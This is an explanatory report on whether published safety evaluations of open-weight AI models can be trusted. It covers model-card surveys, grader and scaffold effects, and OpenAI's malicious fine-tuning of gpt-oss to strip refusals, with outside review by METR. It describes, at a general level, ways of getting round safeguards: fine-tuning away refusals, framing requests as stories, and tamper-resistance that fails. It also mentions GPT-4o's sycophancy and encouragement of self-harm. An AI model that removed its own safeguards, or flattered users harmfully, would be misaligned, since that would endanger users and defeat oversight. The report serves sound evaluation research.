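# The reliability of published safety evaluations for open-weight AI models

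## What a published safety result claims and what a deployer can check

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine the model's output for a given input. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer also supplies the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units the model can process), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight. People often call such models open source, but most developers who release weights withhold the training code and data, as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes.

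The developer is the organisation that trained and released the model, and the deployer is whoever runs it in a product or service. Users reach a closed model only through an app or a programming interface (API), so the developer keeps control of it after release. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after outside testers found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because copies of downloaded weights stay in use whatever the developer does. Deployers also train downloaded models further, merge them with other models or compress them to run on cheaper hardware. Anyone who makes such a derivative can upload it for others to change again, so a deployer may hold a copy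 several steps removed from the one the developer tested.

Developers describe a release in a model card, a document published with the model that covers its purpose, limits, performance and sometimes its safety tests. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, and Hugging Face, a public repository for models, later added it to its model pages. The sections on risks and limitations are optional there, and many developers write little in them.

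### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as answer questions that would help someone make a chemical weapon. A safeguard test measures whether the model refuses or avoids harmful behaviour, with or without an adversary trying to get round the refusal. Neither result implies the other, since a model may know the chemistry but refuse to share it, or comply but get the chemistry wrong. Capability scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, so a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. In a tampering test, testers alter the model's weights or internal states before measuring its behaviour. Malicious fine-tuning is a tampering method in which testers train the model further, as an attacker would, to bring out the most harmful behaviour it is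 capable of.

It also matters when in the process the developer ran the test. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, separate results taken before safeguards from results taken after them. Safeguards here include training the model to refuse as well as filters on its inputs and outputs. A "before" version does not always exist, since developers may train for helpfulness and refusal together. They then have to build a "helpful-only" version, one that answers everything, specially for the test, and they typically keep it private. Bowen and colleagues set out what each combination of results means for release:

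| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model complies with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe behind an API and as open weights | May still be safe to release; needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May suit a restricted API; not open weights | No release of any kind until safeguards improve |

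In this scheme, the case for releasing weights depends only on the model's capability, because anyone who holds the weights can switch off an external filter or undo refusals with further training. But a company that runs a model for its own customers doesn't want to remove the safeguards, and it needs to know how often they will work. The refusal rate in the model card is the relevant number, provided the company can rely on it.

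### Four conditions and one example

Suppose a developer states in its model card that its model "refuses 98% of harmful requests". A company downloads a compressed copy uploaded by a third party, in which each weight takes up less memory. The company adds its own system prompt (standing instructions placed before every user's message) and connects the model to web search and company email. It can rely on the 98% figure only if it runs the model that the developer tested, can obtain and rerun the test, uses the model in conditions like those of the test, and draws a conclusion that the score supports.

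The example fails on identity because the company has a compressed derivative, while the 98% was measured on the original model. Michaelov and colleagues list this kind of compression, along with hardware and software versions, among the details that can change a model's behaviour. The company can partly fix this by downloading the developer's own weights and asking both copies the same questions. A less visible mismatch may remain, because the developer may have tested the model with a filter that is missing from the download or that the company never installed. The company may also know little about where its copy came from. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, describe how safety documentation gets separated from derivatives as people redistribute them. They add that developers rarely disclose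 in any standard form which other models influenced the one they release, for instance by generating its training data, so a deployer cannot tell whether the model's refusals derive from an earlier system.

To rerun the test, the company needs the questions, the grader that decides what counts as a refusal, and the test harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and settings the developer used to run it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends fixing and reporting the random seeds and recording the exact system prompts, scoring rubric and version of any AI model used as judge, because even small changes to a prompt may shift safety judgments substantially. The phrase "harmful requests" specifies none of these details. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) says developers' documents typically give scores, summaries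 or selected examples, without enough material for an outsider to repeat the evaluation.

Even if the developer had named a public benchmark, the company might still have struggled to check the result. According to *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), only 39% of papers that introduce safety benchmarks for language models come with code that runs without modification. The share is 33% for benchmarks of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) cautions that published code and data let others inspect a method but do not show that the material is complete, that it runs, or that anyone has reproduced the result. Even when everything else is public, the grader may not be. HELM Safety, a public suite of safety benchmarks, scores answers with two AI judges, one of which is a closed OpenAI model from May 2024. If OpenAI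 retires that model, nobody can repeat the scoring exactly, even if the tested model is open.

The company's third difficulty is that it uses the model differently from how it was tested. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much this can matter by running four safety benchmarks on six leading models, first with direct questions and then through three scaffolds. Scaffolds are programs that wrap a model so that it works in steps, consults other model calls or splits up a task. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and over-refusal (declining harmless requests). Across 60,112 scored answers, two of the scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which breaks a question into parts, sends them to separate calls and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Gringras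 links that drop to the splitting step, which removed the multiple-choice options from most of the separate calls. Question format had a larger effect than the scaffolds, as switching the same items between multiple choice and open answers shifted measured safety by roughly 5 to 20 points.

The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Under the splitting scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on the sycophancy questions, while Llama 4 gained 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. However, Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and asks for an independent replication. The study also did not measure refusal of dangerous requests, so the company cannot use its results to correct the 98% figure. The company has no good grounds for assuming that its system prompt and tools leave that figure unchanged, or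 for guessing whether they raise or lower it.

Suppose the company overcomes these obstacles, finds the question set, runs it on its own configuration and gets 98% again. Whether it can conclude that the product is safe depends on what the questions measure. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) divide this inference into data, claim and warrant in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. The data are the passes and failures on individual questions. The claim is that a higher-scoring model refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant, which connects the data to the claim, is the assumption that one underlying tendency to refuse drives all the answers.

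Stewart and colleagues checked that assumption against the HELM Safety results. On three of the question sets, the average pass rate across models was between 92% and 94%. These sets are saturated, meaning that most models score near the top and the results no longer distinguish between them. The average on a fourth set, HarmBench, was 67%. A score of 98% would therefore be about five points above average on the saturated sets and 31 points above average on HarmBench.

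A single HarmBench score is hard to interpret because it combines three kinds of question. About half of the 398 usable questions are direct harmful requests, a quarter embed the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to part of the answers from 81 AI models and used them to predict the rest. When they gave each AI model a single refusal ability, the best prediction error was 0.322. Using a separate ability for each kind of question reduced it to 0.258. Two AI models with the same total may therefore differ on the direct requests that worry the company most, though the finding may not hold for a different pool of models.

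Sampling adds further uncertainty. If the invented test had 100 questions, drawn at random from the requests of interest, 98 refusals would be compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 93% to above 99%. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found patterns in their tasks and scoring that undermine the resulting claims. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) draws the lesson that a benchmark can exist without being able to validate a claim about deployment.

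Someone also has to decide what score is acceptable, and Bowen and colleagues show that this decision can change which models seem safe to release. They gave four closed models about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. If 60% is too high, the last two might be safe even as open weights, but the OpenAI models would not be. If anything up to 80% is acceptable, all four might be suitable for deployment. Someone must also decide whether it is acceptable that the company's model answers 2% of harmful requests. If real requests resemble the test, a firm that receives 50 harmful messages a year can expect one harmful answer, and a firm that receives 50,000 can expect a thousand.

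### Reproduction and verification

Reproducing a safety result means running the same test on the same model and getting the same result. Verification also requires establishing that the safety claim is true. For example, a developer's grader might count every answer containing "I can't help with that" as a refusal, even when the model goes on to supply the instructions. Anyone who repeats the test with that grader will get the same 98% as the developer, which shows that the developer reported its number honestly but not whether the model refuses anything.

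The choice of grader can change a study's findings. Gringras found that replacing the AI judge with a keyword-based grader would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. Contamination can also make results misleading. If the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data, the model may have learned to refuse those questions and few others, and a rerun will produce the same inflated score. *EvalSafetyGap* states that reliability is necessary but insufficient, since a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it is meant to measure.

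Reproduction is still useful because it can expose misreported numbers and, if a rerun gives a different result, a changed file or an undisclosed setting. To verify the claim, the company would have to vary what reproduction holds fixed by writing new questions, trying a second grader, reading a sample of the answers itself and testing the model with the company's own system prompt and tools.

### What the weights open to inspection

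Open weights make much of this work possible. A deployer with its own copy of the weights can repeat a test on the same model years later, provided that it also records the software, the hardware and the source and date of the download. Closed models change, sometimes without notice. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between March and June 2023. The deployer can also run an open-weight model without any hidden system prompt or filter, and so distinguish the model's own behaviour from that of the product around it. It can inspect the model's internal states and the probability of every possible output. These probabilities can help to distinguish a firm refusal from one that the model nearly didn't give, which looks the same on the screen. All this takes computing power and skill, although hosting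 services now run many open-weight models cheaply.

Other things stay out of reach unless the developer publishes them. A deployer has partial substitutes for most.

| What the developer may keep private | What the deployer then cannot establish | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Whether the test covered the harms that matter to it | Write its own questions |
| Grader and rubric | What counted as a refusal | Grade its own sample of answers, partly by hand |
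| Training data | Whether contamination raised the score | Test with newly written questions |
| Helpful-only test version | Whether the capability result is right | Train such a version itself, as Bowen and colleagues did with Llama 3 |
| Decision threshold | What score would have stopped the release | Set its own threshold before testing |

The substitutes provide new evidence about the model but do not check the developer's original claim. Training data is the hardest to substitute for, because testing with newly written questions can suggest contamination but cannot show what the developer trained on. A few developers avoid this problem by publishing the training data and code along with the weights, as with Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM.

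## What developers report: reviews of model cards and technical reports

Few developers publish their training data and code, so a deployer usually has to start from the model card and any technical report. Chae and colleagues surveyed the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found that 498 had a model card, 425 an explicit licence and 376 (75.2%) what the survey classes as safety-specific fields. Most popular models therefore come with some text on safety, but the survey's method makes it hard to tell how much of it would help a deployer.

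### What the keyword counts measure

Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words in twelve risk categories from a guide to generative AI by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found words on information security for 288 models, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers for 256, and on harmful bias for 183. But many of the search terms are ordinary words, and an asterisk lets a term match any ending, so harmless text can count. The right-hand column below gives invented examples.

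| Risk category | One of its search terms | Text that would match |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | capabilit* | "improved reasoning capabilities" |
| Information security | availability | "availability of smaller versions" |
| Environmental impacts | environment* | "set up a Python environment" |
| Human-AI configuration | interact* | "try the interactive demo" |
| Obscene or abusive content | synthetic | "trained on synthetic data" |

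The survey counts a model under both CBRN and information security, the two categories with the highest counts, if its developer writes "improved reasoning capabilities". The 256 models counted under CBRN may therefore include many whose cards never mention weapons.

The same problem probably affects the 75.2% figure. The keyword search is the only method Chae and colleagues describe for finding safety content, so the figure is most likely the share of models with at least one match. If so, the remaining quarter is more informative, because those cards contain none of the search terms, not even the ordinary ones. But a developer may have put its safety results in a technical report and only linked to it from the card.

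Keyword counts can also rank cards in the wrong order. A card with a long, general warning about bias, violence, privacy and misinformation will score higher than one with a short table of refusal rates and the name of the test. The second card is more useful to a deployer because someone could try to reproduce its result.

Chae and colleagues then compared each model's keyword count with its total downloads. In several forms of regression, downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the counts (R² below 0.01). Widely used models from DeepSeek and Mistral, along with OpenAI's gpt-oss, appeared among both the sparsely and the extensively documented. A company therefore cannot assume that a more popular model has a fuller card. The result applies only within the top 500 models, so it doesn't establish whether they have better documentation than the rest of the repository.

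The developer's identity mattered more. Models from Meta and Google had many keywords, while Alibaba's Qwen models mostly had few. When Chae and colleagues converted the text of the cards into numerical representations and grouped them by similarity, several groups corresponded to individual developers. One likely reason is that developers reuse much of the text from one card to the next.

Because of that reuse, a single developer can shift the survey's percentages. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, or 96 entries. If Alibaba added one standard paragraph on safety to all of its cards, the overall share with safety content could rise by several points without anyone running a new test. A ranking by downloads also includes old models, such as Meta's OPT models from 2022, when developers had different expectations of what to test. The survey describes what someone browsing the most popular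 downloads would find, but a review of current releases would need a different sample.

### Safety claims that name no test

Chae and colleagues complain that the safety sections of model cards often consist of general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content". That warning is true of almost any language model, and no test result could contradict it. The developers do not describe how they tested the model, what failures they saw or what kinds of attack defeated the safeguards.

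Chae and colleagues say that general warnings leave out realistic misuse, such as role-play and conversations that escalate over several turns. A developer could instead report, for example, that its model refused 95 of 100 direct requests for malware but only 60 of the same requests when the user presented them as part of a story. A deployer could try to repeat that test, and a company building a storytelling app would know to check requests of this kind first.

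The complaint is consistent with a 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards by Liang and colleagues, which Chae and colleagues cite. It found that developers often described a model's limitations and evaluation poorly. Neither complaint is quantified, however. The survey does not establish how many of the 376 models with safety fields have a named test supporting them, which is the number a deployer would most want to know.

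The second complaint is that developers don't disclose upstream models, the earlier models that shaped the one being released. A developer can use another model to write training examples, train its own model to imitate the other's answers or preferences, or have the other model grade answers during training. If the upstream model complies with a certain kind of request that it should refuse, the new model may have learned to do the same, and a deployer who doesn't know about the connection has no reason to check. Chae and colleagues call this the hidden heritage problem.

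Undisclosed upstream models also make good scores harder to interpret. If an upstream model was trained on a benchmark's questions and generated close copies of them as training examples, the new model's score would be contaminated even if its developer had removed the original benchmark from the data. The developer might not know this, particularly if the upstream model is closed.

Licensing makes some models' ancestry easier to trace. DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, carry both the MIT licence and the licence terms of the models DeepSeek built them from, so a deployer who reads the terms can learn which weights DeepSeek started with. Training on another model's answers does not require its weights, so it may leave no record in the licence terms.

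Acceptable use policies, which list forbidden uses, do little to fill these gaps, because a developer can forbid the use of its model for fraud without having tested whether the model helps with fraud. Chae and colleagues found such policies for only 106 of the 500 models. They left out Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Counting it for all 96 Qwen models would raise the share with a policy from 21% to about 40%. A further 61.4% of the models, including Qwen, carry permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which grant broad rights to use and change the model, so a deployer can comply with the licence while using the model in a way that the developer never examined.

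### Three detailed reports on closed models

It is fairer to compare these cards with other developers' reports than with an ideal that no developer meets. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, all on closed models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They looked at benchmarks of knowledge and skills that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and compared the reporting with STREAM, a checklist of what outside readers need to judge such tests.

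STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for answers graded by people and those for answers graded by a model. A developer partly satisfies a criterion by including a minimum set of details and fully satisfies it by adding most or all of the rest. Two of the three reviewers usually scored each test independently, and all three then settled disagreements together. They also sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams and considered objections. The scoring was therefore more careful than a keyword count, although Reed and colleagues accept that others could apply the same criteria differently. All three had also helped to write STREAM.

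OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. On their best-reported tests, Anthropic at least partly satisfied 11 of 23 criteria and Google 5 of 19. When Reed and colleagues combined the three companies' best reporting on each criterion, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly satisfied and 8 were fully satisfied. Much of the missing information was therefore of a kind that a competitor had published. For a test of virology skills, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals.

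Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results only with those of earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see that the model had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. The comparison is imperfect for the virology test because the experts had answered a harder version.

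OpenAI's virology result shows how much a test's format can affect scores. OpenAI asked o3 and its predecessor o1 to pick the single correct answer to each question, and both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later asked the models to identify every correct answer. On that harder task, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have been saturated and so unable to show the difference. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had no published recommendation to follow, and SecureBio's final question set was slightly different. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but readers could not tell from that how the format affected the result.

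All three companies fell short on the same seven criteria. They did not publish example questions or full details of elicitation, or state what results would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic, for instance, reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and how to produce them. Without an example, a reader cannot tell whether the questions called for recalling facts or for planning a difficult procedure. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have withheld questions for security reasons or to avoid contamination, and details of elicitation because they might help attackers or competitors, but say that a company could publish one question with the sensitive parts removed.

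STREAM also includes a criterion for reporting which safeguards were active during a test. This corresponds to the distinction Bowen and colleagues draw between results before and after mitigation. If the developer doesn't report which safeguards were active, a reader may mistake a model's refusal for a missing capability.

If the developer of an open-weight model tests it in an easy format, a deployer can rerun the test in a harder one. Few companies have the expertise or the access to sensitive questions needed to rerun tests on biological weapons, but many could rerun tests of ordinary refusals.

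These findings cover only one kind of risk and three reports, all from companies that were already among the most open about that risk. Reed and colleagues excluded some other companies because they had published no report on their leading model, or too little about these tests for a useful comparison. They did not score any open-weight release, so their figures cannot be compared with the 75.2% in the survey of model cards. A card that the survey counts as having safety content might meet none of STREAM's criteria.

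### Tests for the risks of open weights

A developer could satisfy every STREAM criterion without reporting what happens when someone alters the weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that current evaluation practices, which developers designed largely for closed models, fail to account for the distinct risks of open ones. The researchers reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against their own four criteria for such evaluations. Only one family met all four, and most met none. A developer with dozens of versions of the same model could dominate a ranking of individual downloads, but counting families avoided this problem.

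Casper and colleagues had earlier looked at particular safeguards in a smaller sample. Of the organisations that had released general-purpose models in 2025, they took the ten with the most Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October that year. They chose each organisation's most-downloaded model and checked its model card or technical report for five kinds of safeguard. They recorded whether each safeguard received no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper.

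Developers wrote most about data curation, which here means selecting or filtering training data to make the model safer.

| Longest passage on data curation for safety | Models |
|---|---|
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B, GLM-4.5 |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3, Gemma 3 |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Phi-4 |
| A dedicated section | Granite-3.3 |

Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, in a separate paper on gpt-oss. None of the ten developers mentioned staged release, techniques for tracing copies of the model, or tamper-resistant training, which is meant to keep safeguards working after someone changes the weights. Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video generators, which they included because people commonly use them to make deepfakes. They found one to three sentences on data curation for two of these, FLUX and Wan2.x, and nothing on any of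 the five safeguards for the other four.

The length of a passage is a poor guide to its value, and Casper and colleagues warn against using their table as a scorecard. Some of the longer passages on data curation describe later safety training rather than the removal of harmful material from the initial training data. Developers often don't report how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to do it, which makes their filtering hard to compare. Even with a full account of the filtering, a deployer would still need a test to know whether it had worked.

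The table also leaves out most of the tests that deployers care about. Casper and colleagues reviewed only safeguards particularly relevant to open weights and excluded ordinary tests of a model's answers, so DeepSeek-R1's "no mention" entries for all five safeguards don't mean that its developer published no refusal rates. The review also excluded separate filter models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, because users can remove them, although a company protecting its own customers could benefit from one.

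The count of one in ten also doesn't account for the models' large differences in size and ability. LLaDA-8B has about eight billion weights, while DeepSeek-R1 performed nearly as well as the best closed models when it was released. The lack of a tampering test is more serious for a model that might contain dangerous knowledge.

Casper and colleagues offer three explanations for "no mention" entries: developers are not using these techniques, they are using them without reporting it, or the techniques do not yet work well enough. The last explanation is plausible for tamper-resistant training. Casper and colleagues report that even the best of these defences hold for only several hundred steps of further training when outside testers attack them, so most developers may have had nothing dependable to report.

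The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, is more definite in its *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025). It entered "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for GLM-4.6 (the successor to one of the ten models), the Qwen3 family and xAI's older Grok 1. For GLM-4.6 and Qwen3, it cites Hugging Face. If the evidence is only that the model pages do not describe such safeguards, "none reported" would be the safer entry. But the institute's conclusion is probably right, because a developer with a working defence would have good reason to advertise it.

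The lack of tampering tests is harder to excuse on technical grounds. A company that can train a model can also train it further on harmful examples and measure the result. Casper and colleagues point to two recent toolkits for such tests, but add that these do not cover every form of tampering and that no standard procedure exists. Those limits could explain why developers' tests would be hard to compare, but not why nearly all developers published nothing. Some may have run tests and kept the results private, but deployers cannot use results they cannot see.

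The two reviews of open-weight models only partly corroborate each other, because they share an author, Stephen Casper, and apply different criteria. The one model family that met Paskov and colleagues' criteria may therefore not be gpt-oss. Both reviews found that evaluation suited to open weights was rare, and the later review extends that finding to more models and another six months of releases. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported the results of adversarial fine-tuning done before release.

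## The gpt-oss release: a developer's worst-case tests under outside review

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Chief executive Sam Altman had said in July that more safety tests were necessary, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that determined attackers may change a model before using it. They asked how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become after such changes, and how much that would add to what other open-weight models could already do.

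OpenAI's worst-case tests measured danger against its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches the framework's "High" level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 below that level but had treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High.

### How OpenAI imitated an attacker

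Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. OpenAI staff simulated this attacker using the company's most effective training methods, so the tests should be more demanding than anything a typical hobbyist would attempt.

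OpenAI made two kinds of altered model. The first was trained further to stop it refusing, like the "uncensored" copies of open-weight models that people share online. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. The second kind was also trained in a dangerous field. OpenAI made one version for biology, which could search the web, and one for cybersecurity, which could use a computer terminal. It kept these versions private and described the training only in outline, to avoid helping real attackers.

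### The biology results

OpenAI's main biology tests measured what a model knew about how people create biological threats and how well it could diagnose failed laboratory work. For the newest test, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote up 52 procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, then introduced errors for the model to find. The expert scores below come from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

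| Test | Expert score | Biology version of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (multiple choice) | 63% or 80%, depending on the baseline | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published protocols) | 42% (median) or 54% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

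The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form questions because it always refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version beat the experts, so testing only the released model would have missed a lot. Refusals were rare on the other three tests, so the gains there had to come from the specialised training and web search.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with a version of o3 without refusals. They report that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher on tacit knowledge and lower on the other main tests. They argue that the altered gpt-oss is below High because it is no more capable than o3. This conclusion depends on OpenAI's earlier judgment that o3 itself is below High.

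OpenAI's model card and paper disagree on some details. The card lists o3 as the best model on tacit knowledge, but the paper puts the fine-tuned gpt-oss a point ahead. The card describes the 54% on ProtocolQA as a consensus of experts, and the paper as the 80th percentile. Neither discrepancy would change the overall finding, but readers can't tell which version is right without the underlying results.

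To estimate how much biological capability gpt-oss would add, OpenAI compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, but its lead was small on most tests. It matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA and was within the margin of error of all three on the long-form questions. Its lead was statistically significant only on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss adds. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

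That conclusion depended partly on timing, and the case for releasing the same model earlier would have been weaker. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, ran four further tests and found the fine-tuned gpt-oss about 3–5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during OpenAI's work, too late for SecureBio to include. OpenAI then ran its own comparison of gpt-oss with these two models and cited the results as confirmation that its release would not significantly advance the state of the art.

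Wallace and colleagues also found that one of OpenAI's safeguards, filtering the training data, had no substantial effect. OpenAI had removed about half of several biology datasets from gpt-oss's initial training data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way, and the two scored similarly in biology.

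### The cybersecurity results

The main cybersecurity test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string of text. OpenAI trained the cybersecurity version on easier challenges and kept the professional-level set for the final test. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. The fine-tuned version scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points lower than o3.

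OpenAI also used five simulated computer networks, in which a model had to chain several attack steps together. No model completed any of these unaided. The paper implies that some succeeded with hints, but the card says none did.

Wallace and colleagues say the improvement was small partly because the original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing also contributed little. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time or giving up too soon, which gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to overcome.

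A patient attacker can try more than 12 times. To estimate how much this would help, the researchers fitted their results to the formula

success within *k* attempts (%) = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α))

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, α would equal 1. A lower value means the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each extra attempt helps less. Extrapolating from this curve suggests the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Wallace and colleagues consider that feasible for a well-funded attacker searching published code for flaws, but think it would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The "worst case" here therefore depends on how many attempts the tester allows.

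The worst-case estimate also depends on its date. OpenAI's researchers concede that they used simple tools and fairly small training sets, and that better supporting software might raise the scores. An attacker in 2026 can combine the same weights with tools that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests.

### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to examine its fine-tuning methods: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR reviewed how OpenAI designed and ran the tests but did not repeat them.

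OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data, and transcripts of tests. It also held a question session with them. The draft results and the transcripts came from a fine-tuned o4-mini because OpenAI had not yet run the full experiments on gpt-oss. The reviewers could therefore influence the design of the final tests before they were run, which is more useful than commenting afterwards.

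METR's review was narrow. METR could recommend better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, or additional tests, but only if the recommendations concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. The review also excluded actors with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights.

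METR made 17 recommendations. By OpenAI's count it incorporated nine of them, while METR's own table adds up to eight. METR classed six as high-urgency, and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of these:

- OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance and reran all the models on it.
- It added training examples that more closely resembled ProtocolQA.
- It published results showing how scores change with more computing power per question.
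- It stated its assumptions about the attacker's money, skills and data.
- It reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing, which helps readers separate refusals from lack of ability.

The sixth was a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and said it had acted on 11. One it rejected was to use a stronger elicitation method on every test. In this method, the model generates several candidate answers or steps and the best is kept. OpenAI had tried it on some tests and expected little gain from using it on the rest.

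METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. It says that its conclusions did not change during approval, but that it made one material edit. METR had originally mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper when discussing OpenAI's response on the criteria for High. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers its drafts confidential. Readers therefore know that the two versions differed on a disputed point, but not what the differences were.

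METR's review is good evidence that OpenAI took its worst-case tests seriously and improved them in response to criticism, but it cannot confirm the scores because METR did not run the tests. SecureBio did test a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, so its results are the closest thing to an outside check on the altered model. However, the public knows about those results mainly through OpenAI's summary.

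### The unpublished thresholds

When METR brought up the criteria again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. Pre-registration means fixing the standard before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. But OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

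OpenAI publishes some expert scores as indicative thresholds, including the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. Neither document explains how many thresholds a model must cross before OpenAI classes it as High. Wallace and colleagues describe the decision as holistic and say OpenAI also considers threat models and safeguards.

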